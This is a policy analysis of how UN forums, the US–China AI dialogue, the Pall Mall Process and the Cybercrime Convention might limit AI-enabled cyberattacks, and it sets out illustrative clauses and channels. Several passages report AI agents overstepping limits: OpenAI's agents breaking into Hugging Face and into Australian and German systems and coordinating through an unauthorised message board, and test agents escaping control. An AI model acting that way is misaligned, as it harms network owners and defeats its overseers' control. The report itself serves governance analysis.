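Companies, universities and non-profit organisations need accreditation to attend, and a single state can block it without giving a reason, as the policy observatory Digital Watch notes. By July, states had objected to more than 60 organisations, according to a youth group's statement in the United Nations transcript of the session for non-governmental speakers. Accredited organisations may attend the plenary and speak in that session. They may also speak after states on other items if the chair allows it and time remains.

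Rival governments have used this power. Estonia, with the EU's support, objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian company it accused of supporting Russian cyber operations, and published its reasons. Russia objected to four organisations whose advice Italy wanted. Italy consulted them anyway and told the plenary that its statement had benefited from their contributions.

States would have to rely heavily on outside knowledge to set an AI limit. Developers know best whether an agent can be confined to one network or whether safeguards survive retraining, but a state that expected an answer it disliked could try to exclude the company able to give it. Italy's workaround helps only if a government is willing to speak for the excluded company. The chair has also set up a pool of experts for the thematic groups. Egypt, which co-leads the first group, called discussing threats without qualified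 experts "a waste of time". China wants states to settle the topics before choosing experts to match.

### What states have said about AI

During the second OEWG, states identified AI security as a threat for the first time, along with ransomware and commercial intrusion tools, a speaker told the General Assembly's First Committee (United Nations). Also on the subject of threats, the final report of July 2025 added that AI systems and the data used to train them need protection, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

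In one of the group's debates on norms, South Africa was open to adding one that covered both cyber operations that use AI and attacks on AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*. The final report did not include such a norm, but states again left the list of norms open to additions (UN OEWG).

At the July 2026 plenary, nearly every statement on threats mentioned AI, though the American one did not. Singapore gave the clearest account, saying that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws faster, run thousands of attacks at once for little money, and operate with less skill. South Korea said that frontier models had transformed the threat since the OEWG finished a year earlier. Vanuatu, which lost digital systems in two cyclones and an earthquake, worried that AI-generated evacuation notices could send people toward danger.

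UNIDIR's summary of the session conveys the general mood fairly well but is unreliable on who said what. UNIDIR prepared it with AI tools and warns that it may contain errors. It names France, Japan and Brazil among the states that called AI a "force multiplier", but none of them used that phrase in the transcripts. France said AI was making attacks faster and larger without yet fundamentally changing their nature. Japan called AI-assisted attacks an urgent challenge, and Brazil spoke mainly about deepfakes and disinformation. Chile came closest when it said AI could "multiply existing threats". The summary also dates Tonga's ransomware example to 2023, but Tonga told the plenary that the attack on its health records happened in June 2025.

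Some states warned against duplicating other UN talks, as UNIDIR says. New Zealand wanted the forum to stick to building a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. Israel also urged states not to duplicate diplomatic work, and Switzerland pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Estonia said the forum was not meant for "negotiating international rules on AI governance" but should address AI where it clearly falls within the forum's mandate. Brazil, by contrast, wanted to bring the talks on AI and cybersecurity that like-minded governments now hold among themselves into the UN forum, where every country can take part.

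China and Russia at first wanted other UN bodies to deal with AI, but now raise it themselves. China asked states to consider global standards for testing the risks of large AI models, according to the UN transcript of 21 July. Russia wanted to discuss technology companies, including AI developers, that work for armed forces and intelligence services. One likely reason is that the leading American developers now matter more to both countries' security, and each country can veto the result in this forum.

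### Implement, add or bind

States have argued for years about whether to carry out the eleven norms, add to them or replace voluntary norms with a treaty. These positions overlap, but a government's position largely determines how it would respond to an AI limit.

The camp that wants to **implement existing norms first** is probably the largest. It includes the EU, the United States, Switzerland and the Pacific Islands Forum, which spoke for 15 countries. Japan and Britain argued against new norms in December 2024 (Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024)), and delegations from Africa, Europe and the Pacific preferred to focus on the existing ones in July 2025 (Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025)).

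States have different reasons for resisting new norms. Many Pacific states are still working out which of their infrastructure is critical and cannot keep up with a longer list of commitments. Kiribati wants to "consolidate before we expand" but would consider new questions later if there was evidence for them. The United States was much firmer, telling the plenary that the forum would succeed by building on existing consensus, "not by searching for gaps that do not exist". Switzerland saw no need for new norms on AI because the existing ones were not written for any particular technology. A sponsor might win over Kiribati with patience and good evidence, but the United States objects on principle.

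A more varied group of states makes the case for **new norms**. Türkiye made the most specific proposal on AI in July. It asked the forum to explore voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying "high-capacity AI models", rules on access to the most sensitive capabilities, and structured sharing of information on AI-enabled incidents. Pakistan wanted clear commitments that critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, is off-limits in peace and war. Armenia accepted that states could add voluntary norms over time by consensus. China called for "new international rules" on emerging technologies without saying whether they should be binding.

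Russia and Cuba want a **binding treaty**. Cuba asked for one to fill what it sees as gaps in the law. Russia particularly emphasized binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association. The United States replied that a treaty is impossible while some members are attacking others. France said those promoting a new treaty were also the first to violate the UN Charter. Rupp notes that some states opposed a thematic group on international law because Russia might have used it to promote its proposed convention.

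The consensus rule favours the first camp, since the existing norms stay in place if states reach no agreement. When the OEWG ended, Western governments asked to defer decisions on new norms to the permanent forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. That forum now exists, and most of those governments still want to implement the existing norms before discussing new ones.

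### The first thematic group

AI fits within the first thematic group's topic, which UNIDIR lists as emerging ICT threats and the "impacts of technological developments affecting critical infrastructure". The second group will work on the basic capacities that states need to protect such infrastructure. The pairing resembles Germany's request in July that both groups start from the same problem.

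López sent states an initial proposal for the topics at the end of August and guiding questions in mid-November. Both groups first meet on 7–11 December 2026, so they had no results as of 5 December.

A good first meeting could show which parts of an AI limit governments understand in the same way, though it would not produce a norm. The Netherlands suggested working through fictional scenarios, with each state explaining what responsible behaviour would look like. Nigeria supported this, and Egypt wanted to use real cases. One scenario could follow a military AI agent that leaves the network its operators chose and shuts down a hospital in a third country. Delegates would have to say whether the operators should have been able to stop it, whom they should have warned, and whether the accident breached norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure. They could answer without committing their governments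 to any wording.

### Taking a draft through the calendar

Suppose Türkiye, alone or with other states, sponsored the five illustrative clauses on AI-enabled attacks. Clause 1 protects hospitals, electricity and water from AI-run disruption and hidden access. Clause 2 requires an official to approve other intrusions abroad, and clause 3 requires operators to be able to confine and stop the AI system. Clause 4 restricts the release of highly capable attack systems. Clause 5 exempts testing that a system's owner has agreed to.

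| When | Step | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | First thematic group discusses AI and critical infrastructure | The group can discuss the idea but cannot adopt it |
| Early to mid-2027 | Co-facilitators consult states on a recommendation | Any state, if drafts need consensus at this stage |
| 2027 plenary | States decide whether to adopt the text | Any state |
| Late 2027 | General Assembly considers a resolution on the result | A majority, if states vote |
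| 2028–29 | States try again in two more plenaries, perhaps with an extra group | Any state |
| 2030 | Review conference decides how the forum continues | Any state |

The sponsors would not need a new agenda item. States have already adopted the agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries, and its item on norms includes the possibility of developing more. The draft would first be at risk between December and the 2027 plenary, when the co-facilitators decide what to report. A state that opposed an AI norm could insist that they include only points on which everyone agrees. The draft might then go no further, even though no one had formally rejected it.

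Each clause would face different opponents in the plenary.

**Clause 1** already has some support. Pakistan's proposal covers nearly the same three services and goes further by also applying in war. Singapore and Poland both complained about attackers who gain hidden access to disrupt systems later. But the clause would restrict what the United States and China accuse each other of doing, and either could block it. The sponsors would probably have to drop the ban on hidden access, leaving a ban on AI-run disruption that closely resembles norm 13(f).

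Intelligence services would dislike **Clause 2** because it regulates how they authorise operations. Cuba, which wants states to use ICTs only for peaceful purposes, could object that the clause accepts hacking as long as an official has approved it. Iran, which used its July statement to accuse the United States and Israel of daily cyberattacks, might raise the same objection.

**Clause 3** has the best chance of adoption. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned the plenary about indiscriminate attacks and "uncontrolled escalation" as AI spreads in cyber operations, and no government argued for a right to release agents it cannot stop. The sponsors could improve the clause's chances by removing the reference to AI. Brazil wants recommendations to be as technology-neutral as possible, and Israel also asked for a neutral approach. A rule that states should not begin any cyber operation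 they cannot confine and stop would cover both AI agents and self-spreading programs like NotPetya. It would also partly answer Switzerland's objection because it would no longer be an AI norm. The United States could still argue that there is no gap to fill.

Many delegations could say that **clause 4** belongs in another forum because it regulates what companies release, which Estonia's distinction between cyber threats and AI governance would place under AI governance. Governments without a leading AI developer may also see a limit on release as a way to keep the best defensive tools from them. Algeria warned of a "security divide" if advanced capabilities stay in the hands of a few, and France described a similar gap between those with access to frontier models and everyone else.

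To reassure them, the sponsors would probably have to protect developing countries' lawful use of ICT tools. The OEWG's revised draft did this, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*. **Clause 5** has no obvious opponent, but it is only an exception to clauses 1 to 3.

So by 2027 the sponsors might have a neutrally worded clause 3 and a reduced clause 1, but even those would need American consent. Adoption that year looks very unlikely.

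The forum has a somewhat better chance of adopting a limit in later years. López's term covers 2026 and 2027, so a new chair could bring different priorities in 2028. Rupp expects the first group either to continue with critical infrastructure or to choose another problem in its third and fourth years. By then, the Pacific states may also have the record of implementation they want before taking on new commitments.

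States could most easily trade concessions at the 2030 review conference. One camp might accept a norm on controlling AI agents if another dropped its demand for treaty talks or agreed to a stronger programme of implementation. The OEWG ended in 2025 with a similar bargain over new norms and the voluntary checklist. But negotiators could equally give up an AI clause to save something else. Four years is also a long time to wait for a rule about AI agents, and France conceded in July that diplomacy cannot always keep pace with technology.

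Sponsors who lost patience could go to the General Assembly's First Committee, where states vote on resolutions, as China reminded the plenary. A majority there could adopt the five clauses despite a few objections. The clauses would be no less binding than the eleven norms, but a government that had voted against the clauses could say it never accepted them.

### Guidance, checklist and notification

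States could also address AI through three existing tools without adding a norm, but none of these would amount to a red line.

| Outcome | What it could add on AI | Who already supports the tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on an existing norm | A statement that the norm applies to attacks by AI agents | France wants to examine how the norms apply to AI | Cannot change the norm's wording |
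| Voluntary checklist | Questions about how a state supervises its AI agents | African Group, Pacific Islands Forum | Governments assess themselves |
| Notice through the contact directory | Early warning of a runaway agent | EU, Russia, Pacific Islands Forum | Forbids nothing |

#### Guidance on norm 13(f)

France wants the thematic groups to look more deeply at how the framework, especially the voluntary norms, applies to AI. Switzerland argues that the existing norms already suffice, so it should be willing to put that in writing. The forum could state in a single sentence that norm 13(f) applies equally whether a person or an AI system carries out the operation. It could add a second sentence stating that deploying an agent counts as conducting the operation.

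This would still need consensus, but governments use such texts. In July, for example, the EU published an overview of how its members carry out the norms, organised around the experts' 2021 guidance. However, the word "intentionally" would remain in the norm.

#### The checklist

The OEWG chair's checklist of practical actions for carrying out the norms has wide support among countries that would have to do most of the new work. The African Group wants states to use and develop the checklist, with each government free to adapt it. The Pacific Islands Forum asked for accompanying guidance, help with capacity and exchanges between states, and suggested that the thematic groups continue the work on it. Brazil had proposed the checklist as a subject for the first group in March.

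States could add a few questions about AI to the checklist. Who approves the use of an AI agent in a foreign network? How would operators stop it? Does the government require companies that test such agents to isolate them from the internet? A ministry that had to answer might discover that nobody was responsible for these matters. Adding these questions is probably the easiest way to get some of clauses 2 and 3 into a UN document, because the checklist only prompts governments to consider what they do.

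A checklist would do little to constrain states' behaviour. Oman, which has written the eleven UN norms into its national cyber policy, suggested a tool for assessing whether states follow them. Such a tool would be far more useful to the victim of a cyberattack, but governments that run offensive operations would have strong reason to block it.

#### The contact directory

The points-of-contact directory lists both technical and diplomatic officials. In March, the EU, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Arab Group were among those who wanted it working quickly, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia also wants to improve it, so the directory is one of the few subjects on which Russia and the EU ask for roughly the same thing.

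Governments seem reluctant to use the directory for accusations. Russia complained in July that none of the countries blaming it for cyberattacks had first contacted it through the directory, and concluded that they either had no evidence or had invented the incidents. France answered that it had exhausted the appropriate channels, and Germany said it had complained to Russia directly. Neither said it had used the directory. A government with a serious accusation may well prefer to use its embassy, where it can control who sees the evidence.

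The directory is better suited to reports of runaway agents, because the sender would be disclosing its own problem. Suppose a company in one country discovers that its test agent has entered a foreign ministry's network. The company's government could tell the other government's technical contact which system the agent had reached, when it got in, and whether it was still running. It could do so without admitting legal responsibility.

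Türkiye's proposal for sharing information on AI-enabled incidents could give states a standard form for these messages. Rupp warns against giving the UN an operational role in exchanging threat data, because such exchanges work best among far fewer than 193 members. A notice about a runaway agent avoids most of that problem because it would go only to the countries affected. States would need consensus to adopt a common form in the plenary, but any two governments listed in the directory could start sending these notices now.

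## Other channels for limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks

The Global Mechanism suits two of the five kinds of limit reasonably well. It can repeat that states should leave hospitals and power grids alone, and it could plausibly ask them to keep control of their AI agents. It is poorly suited to the other three. A limit on release has to bind the companies that publish models, and a UN norm can only ask governments to regulate them. A limit on capability needs people who test models and keep revising the tests, but the forum makes decisions only once a year. A limit on autonomy depends heavily on whether the United States and China would both comply, and under the consensus rule any of the other 191 members could block an agreement between them.

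Governments could take these limits elsewhere. The bodies below differ greatly in who belongs to them and in how far they can bind anyone.

| Channel | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Can bind every UN member |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and researchers | None |
| Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None |
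| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Political understanding only |
| Pall Mall Process | A few dozen states, with companies and non-profits | Voluntary code |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | States that ratify it | Binding on them, once 40 have ratified |

### The Security Council

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI (the most advanced models) for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France first had to explain why the subject belonged there, since the Council deals with threats to international peace and security. It argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, in cyber operations as well as in biology and chemistry.

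Some of the invited speakers made proposals that would help against cyberattacks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A ban on AI-enabled hacking would be much harder to start with, because so many governments hack. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI.

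The United States, China and Russia, all permanent members of the Security Council, disagreed about international governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. That support was general, so it may not extend to a text restricting Chinese hackers. Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

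If its permanent members changed their minds, the Security Council could bind all UN members at once, without ratification, which no other channel can do. Its Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to stop its developers from releasing systems that can break into well-defended networks unless those systems have tested safeguards. In 2004 some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the rest of the world. They would probably complain more loudly about AI, because two of the permanent members are home to most of the leading developers.

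The Council's record on detecting breaches is mixed. Under Resolution 1540, it relies largely on what states report about their own laws. For some sanctions it has appointed expert panels, and the panel on North Korea investigated dozens of suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies. Russia ended that panel's work in March 2024 by vetoing its renewal. International investigators can evidently do useful work on cyberattacks, but any of the five permanent members can veto the renewal of their mandate.

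A more realistic use of the Security Council is a public meeting after a serious attack. Adding an item to the agenda takes nine votes, and no member can veto it. If an AI agent shut down a country's hospitals, that country's government could present its evidence at the meeting, even if the accused state would later veto any resolution. The meeting would not impose limits on such attacks, but governments would have to respond in public.

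### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The Global Dialogue is a short annual meeting at which governments, companies and researchers discuss AI policy, first in Geneva in July 2026 and next in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary, and it has no power to impose rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

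The Panel's main contribution on cyberattacks is evidence. In September, just as the General Assembly's session opened, the Panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, including how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Panel could do similar work on capability by comparing the tests that now give diplomats conflicting results and describing a dangerous level of ability in words. It could also propose the definition of an AI incident that Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, asked the Council for.

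American opposition matters less in the General Assembly than in the Global Mechanism, because the Assembly can decide by majority vote. In February 2026 it approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A majority of states could likewise endorse a definition or threshold that the Panel had suggested. But the Panel cannot make an American company hand over a model or its logs. It depends on what developers publish and what national testing institutes choose to share, and it would probably learn from the press if a company concealed a dangerous result.

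Both bodies also cover only non-military AI. That includes company agents that escape from tests and downloaded models that criminals use, but not agents that armed forces run. Intelligence services would surely claim the same exemption. A developer could therefore sell a model to the public under a standard the Dialogue had encouraged, and supply a version without safeguards to a military cyber command, which the standard would not cover.

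China says it wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI and also wants to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). These aims might support each other, because the Dialogue could let other countries comment on whatever China and the United States produced, though the American position at the Council suggests that the United States would not want that.

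### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

AI-enabled cyberattacks were reportedly a main reason for the US-China AI talks. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) described press reports that curbing such attacks topped the American list, while Beijing wanted to reopen the question of export controls on advanced chips. According to these reports, which relied on anonymous officials, the United States proposed that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information that would help stop attacks before they spread.

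The Chinese and US governments' announcements were less specific. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

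These arrangements do not restrict what either country may build or do. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that they have no enforcement or verification and are therefore not arms control. Lonergan prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, like those the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to make accidental escalation less likely.

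By that standard, the incident channel could be valuable for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a test agent, and the agent begins probing American water utilities. American analysts would see an intrusion from China into systems that Chinese state hackers have entered before, and might reasonably assume an attack was under way. A prompt warning from Beijing could prevent a dangerous response, and would give the utilities a better chance of finding the agent before it did harm.

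Such a warning will arrive only if the laboratory notices the escape and tells its government, and the government then decides to admit the failure to a rival. OpenAI said that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, even though both companies are American. The channel therefore needs domestic rules that make companies report quickly to their governments. The two governments also have to agree on what counts as serious. As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

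#### What November produced

In a speech on the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what Washington expected from the November round: the US and China would exchange methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (ChinaTechNews.com's version of the same story).

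Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, Bessent announced that they had nevertheless agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

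This understanding is the closest the two powers have come to a limit on autonomy, but it leaves much open for cyberattacks. Most state hacking is espionage, which is not a major military action and often not a military one at all. Sabotaging a national power grid would presumably count as major, but wiping one company's computers might not. Requiring that a human be "involved" is also a weak limit. If a general orders an offensive and an AI agent then decides which substations to disable, a human has been involved in launching the operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

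The two countries could make the promise more useful by agreeing in their dialogue that an official must approve the target and intended effect of any disruptive cyber operation. Neither country could check the other's approvals, so a breach would come to light only through espionage, a leak, or an AI agent behaving so oddly that nobody could believe a person had chosen its targets. Still, if each government told its commanders about the promise, officials who wanted tight control over AI agents could cite it in internal debates.

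Exchanging test methods is a more promising way to limit capability. American and Chinese testers who used similar methods could at least agree on which commercial models can break into hardened networks. Each government could then require safeguards for those models under its own law. Neither would have to reveal the models its intelligence services use, which makes the exchange acceptable to both but means it would not cover those models.

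A bargain on the release of open-weight models would be harder to reach, because both governments would have to give up something they regard as central to winning the AI race. Bessent complained after Shenzhen about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. China might conceivably restrict such releases in return for better access to chips. But the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the two presidents met, and Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against the Chinese models.

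Linking the AI talks to trade could help because trade negotiators are best placed to threaten economic penalties. Chinese restraint appeared to depend on such a threat from Washington when the United States and China agreed in 2015 to stop commercial hacking. However, trade negotiators do not run cyber operations, and a quarrel over tariffs could suspend the AI talks just when the governments needed to discuss an incident. A separate military channel would therefore be worth having. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

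### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to address the market for hacking tools and services, including spyware, hacking for hire and the trade in unknown software flaws. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part alongside governments. In April 2025, more than twenty states endorsed a voluntary code of practice on how they regulate vendors, what they buy and how they supervise their own use of such tools.

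This channel already comes closer than the others to a limit on release. Participants could agree that the code applies to AI agents sold for breaking into networks. Vendors would then have to check who their customers are, and governments would refuse to buy from vendors that also supplied criminals. This would add some detail to norm 13(i), on malicious tools, and would not need Russian or Chinese consent.

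The code's influence comes largely from government purchasing. Governments are the main customers for advanced spyware, so a vendor that loses their business may not survive. The largest AI developers earn their money from the general public and ordinary companies. If twenty defence ministries pledged to buy only from responsible suppliers, the pledge would worry a small firm that sells attack agents but would hardly affect these developers.

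Much of the problem lies outside commercial sales. Attackers can download open-weight models for free, and someone who gives away an attack framework has no customers to check. To cover these cases, participants would have to extend the process from selling to publishing. Some might leave if they did, because the change would also affect universities and security researchers.

Outsiders have discovered most of the known abuses of spyware. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and at Amnesty International examined the phones of journalists and activists and found traces of particular products. That method may work less well on AI agents, which can write new software for each victim and leave nothing that identifies the vendor. The code also has gaps in its membership. Israel, home to NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, did not endorse it in April 2025, and neither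 did China or Russia. A vendor that disliked the rules could move to a country outside the process.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia started the negotiations that led to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. At a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states and organisations signed it, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union, though not the United States. Unlike the eleven norms, the convention creates legal duties. Each party must criminalise certain acts, including breaking into a computer system, damaging data and seriously hindering a system's operation. Parties must also cooperate in collecting electronic evidence and extraditing suspects.

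These crimes do not depend on the tool used. A gang that disables a water company with a downloaded AI model commits the same offence as one that types the commands itself, and investigators do not need to show that a state was behind the attack. The convention therefore deals well with the private attackers that norms 13(c) and 13(f) do not cover.

The convention also covers some suppliers of attack tools. Parties must criminalise selling, distributing or otherwise making available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for these offences, if the supplier intends criminals to use it. A general-purpose AI model would not meet that description, but a copy retrained to stop refusing criminal requests and then advertised to ransomware gangs probably would. Attack frameworks are a less clear case because their developers often wrote them for legitimate testing, which the convention exempts.

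Intent is again the obstacle for escaped agents. A company whose test agent breaks into a foreign database by mistake did not intend the unauthorised access, so it has probably committed no crime under the convention. States could cover such accidents with a supplementary protocol that makes it a crime to operate an AI agent recklessly. The convention allows protocols once it has 60 parties, and the parties can adopt one by a two-thirds vote if efforts to reach consensus fail. A single state could block a text in the Global Mechanism but could not block a protocol. However, a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

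Police would normally discover a breach after a victim complained. AI may help investigators if the criminal used a hosted model, because the developer then has a record of every request, which it does not have for a downloaded model. The convention requires parties to be able to order companies to preserve and hand over stored data, so a prosecutor abroad could ask the developer's government for that record.

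The UN convention does little about states' own hackers. A government that runs an operation will not prosecute the officers who carried it out, and many countries refuse to extradite their citizens. Human rights groups and technology companies also opposed the treaty during the negotiations. They feared that its broad powers to collect evidence would help repressive governments pursue critics, and that countries might use its hacking offences against security researchers. The United States has less need of the new treaty because it already belongs to the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention, which contains similar offences. The main thing the UN convention could add is cooperation with China and Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, but trust is weakest with those two countries.

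### Dividing the limits among the channels

Each kind of limit has a channel that suits it better than the others do, though none of the matches is complete.

| Limit on | Most suitable channel | What it could adopt | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Global Mechanism | A statement that norm 13(f) applies to AI agents | Any penalty for a breach |
| Autonomy | US–China dialogue | A promise that officials approve targets and effects | A way to check, and all other states |
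| Release | Pall Mall Process, with the cybercrime convention for criminal suppliers | Conditions for selling attack agents, and prosecution of those who arm criminals | Free open-weight models |
| Capability | US–China exchange on testing, with the Scientific Panel | Comparable tests and a shared description of dangerous ability | Models that states keep secret |
| Control | Global Mechanism for the rule, US–China channel for alerts | A duty to be able to stop an agent, and warnings when one escapes | Alerts to third countries |

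Most limits on the release and capability of AI models have to come from national law, because only a government can fine a company for publishing a dangerous model. An international body can agree on which models count as dangerous.

The best argument for negotiating the limits separately is that each needs the consent of different parties. A shared test for commercial models does not require Cuba's approval, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing on human approval does not have to wait for a plenary in New York. If all five limits went into one text, every government could object to the clause it liked least. Separate channels also reduce the damage from a failure. The chip dispute may stall the US–China dialogue, but British and French officials could go on tightening the rules for hacking companies. The Center on International Cooperation already sees AI governance advancing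 through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal and the UN's universal bodies, where the first two might eventually meet.

However, dividing the issue among several channels hurts the least powerful countries most. Neither Australia nor Germany, whose systems OpenAI's agents entered, belongs to the US–China channel, and nothing public suggests that either power would pass on an alert. Vanuatu can speak in the Global Mechanism but has no seat in Shenzhen. Small foreign ministries already struggle to follow one UN process on cybersecurity, so having several processes would favour governments with large staffs. Division also makes it easier for states to avoid a subject. A state that dislikes a limit on release can tell the cyber forum that the limit belongs under AI governance, then tell the Global Dialogue that it is a security matter.

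Negotiating each limit separately also makes bargaining harder, because negotiators have less to offer. In a single negotiation, a developing country might accept restrictions on open models in return for access to defensive tools, and China might agree to restraint in return for chips.

The benefits of dividing the work among several channels seem to outweigh the drawbacks, mainly because no single forum both includes all the necessary governments and can test a model. But the channels would need to share definitions. If "serious incident" means a patient's death in one body and any unauthorised login in another, a developer will not know what to report, and its government may alert China to an event that it does not mention to Australia. The Scientific Panel could draft a common definition without any state's permission. The United States voted against the Panel's membership, but its negotiators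 could still use the wording.
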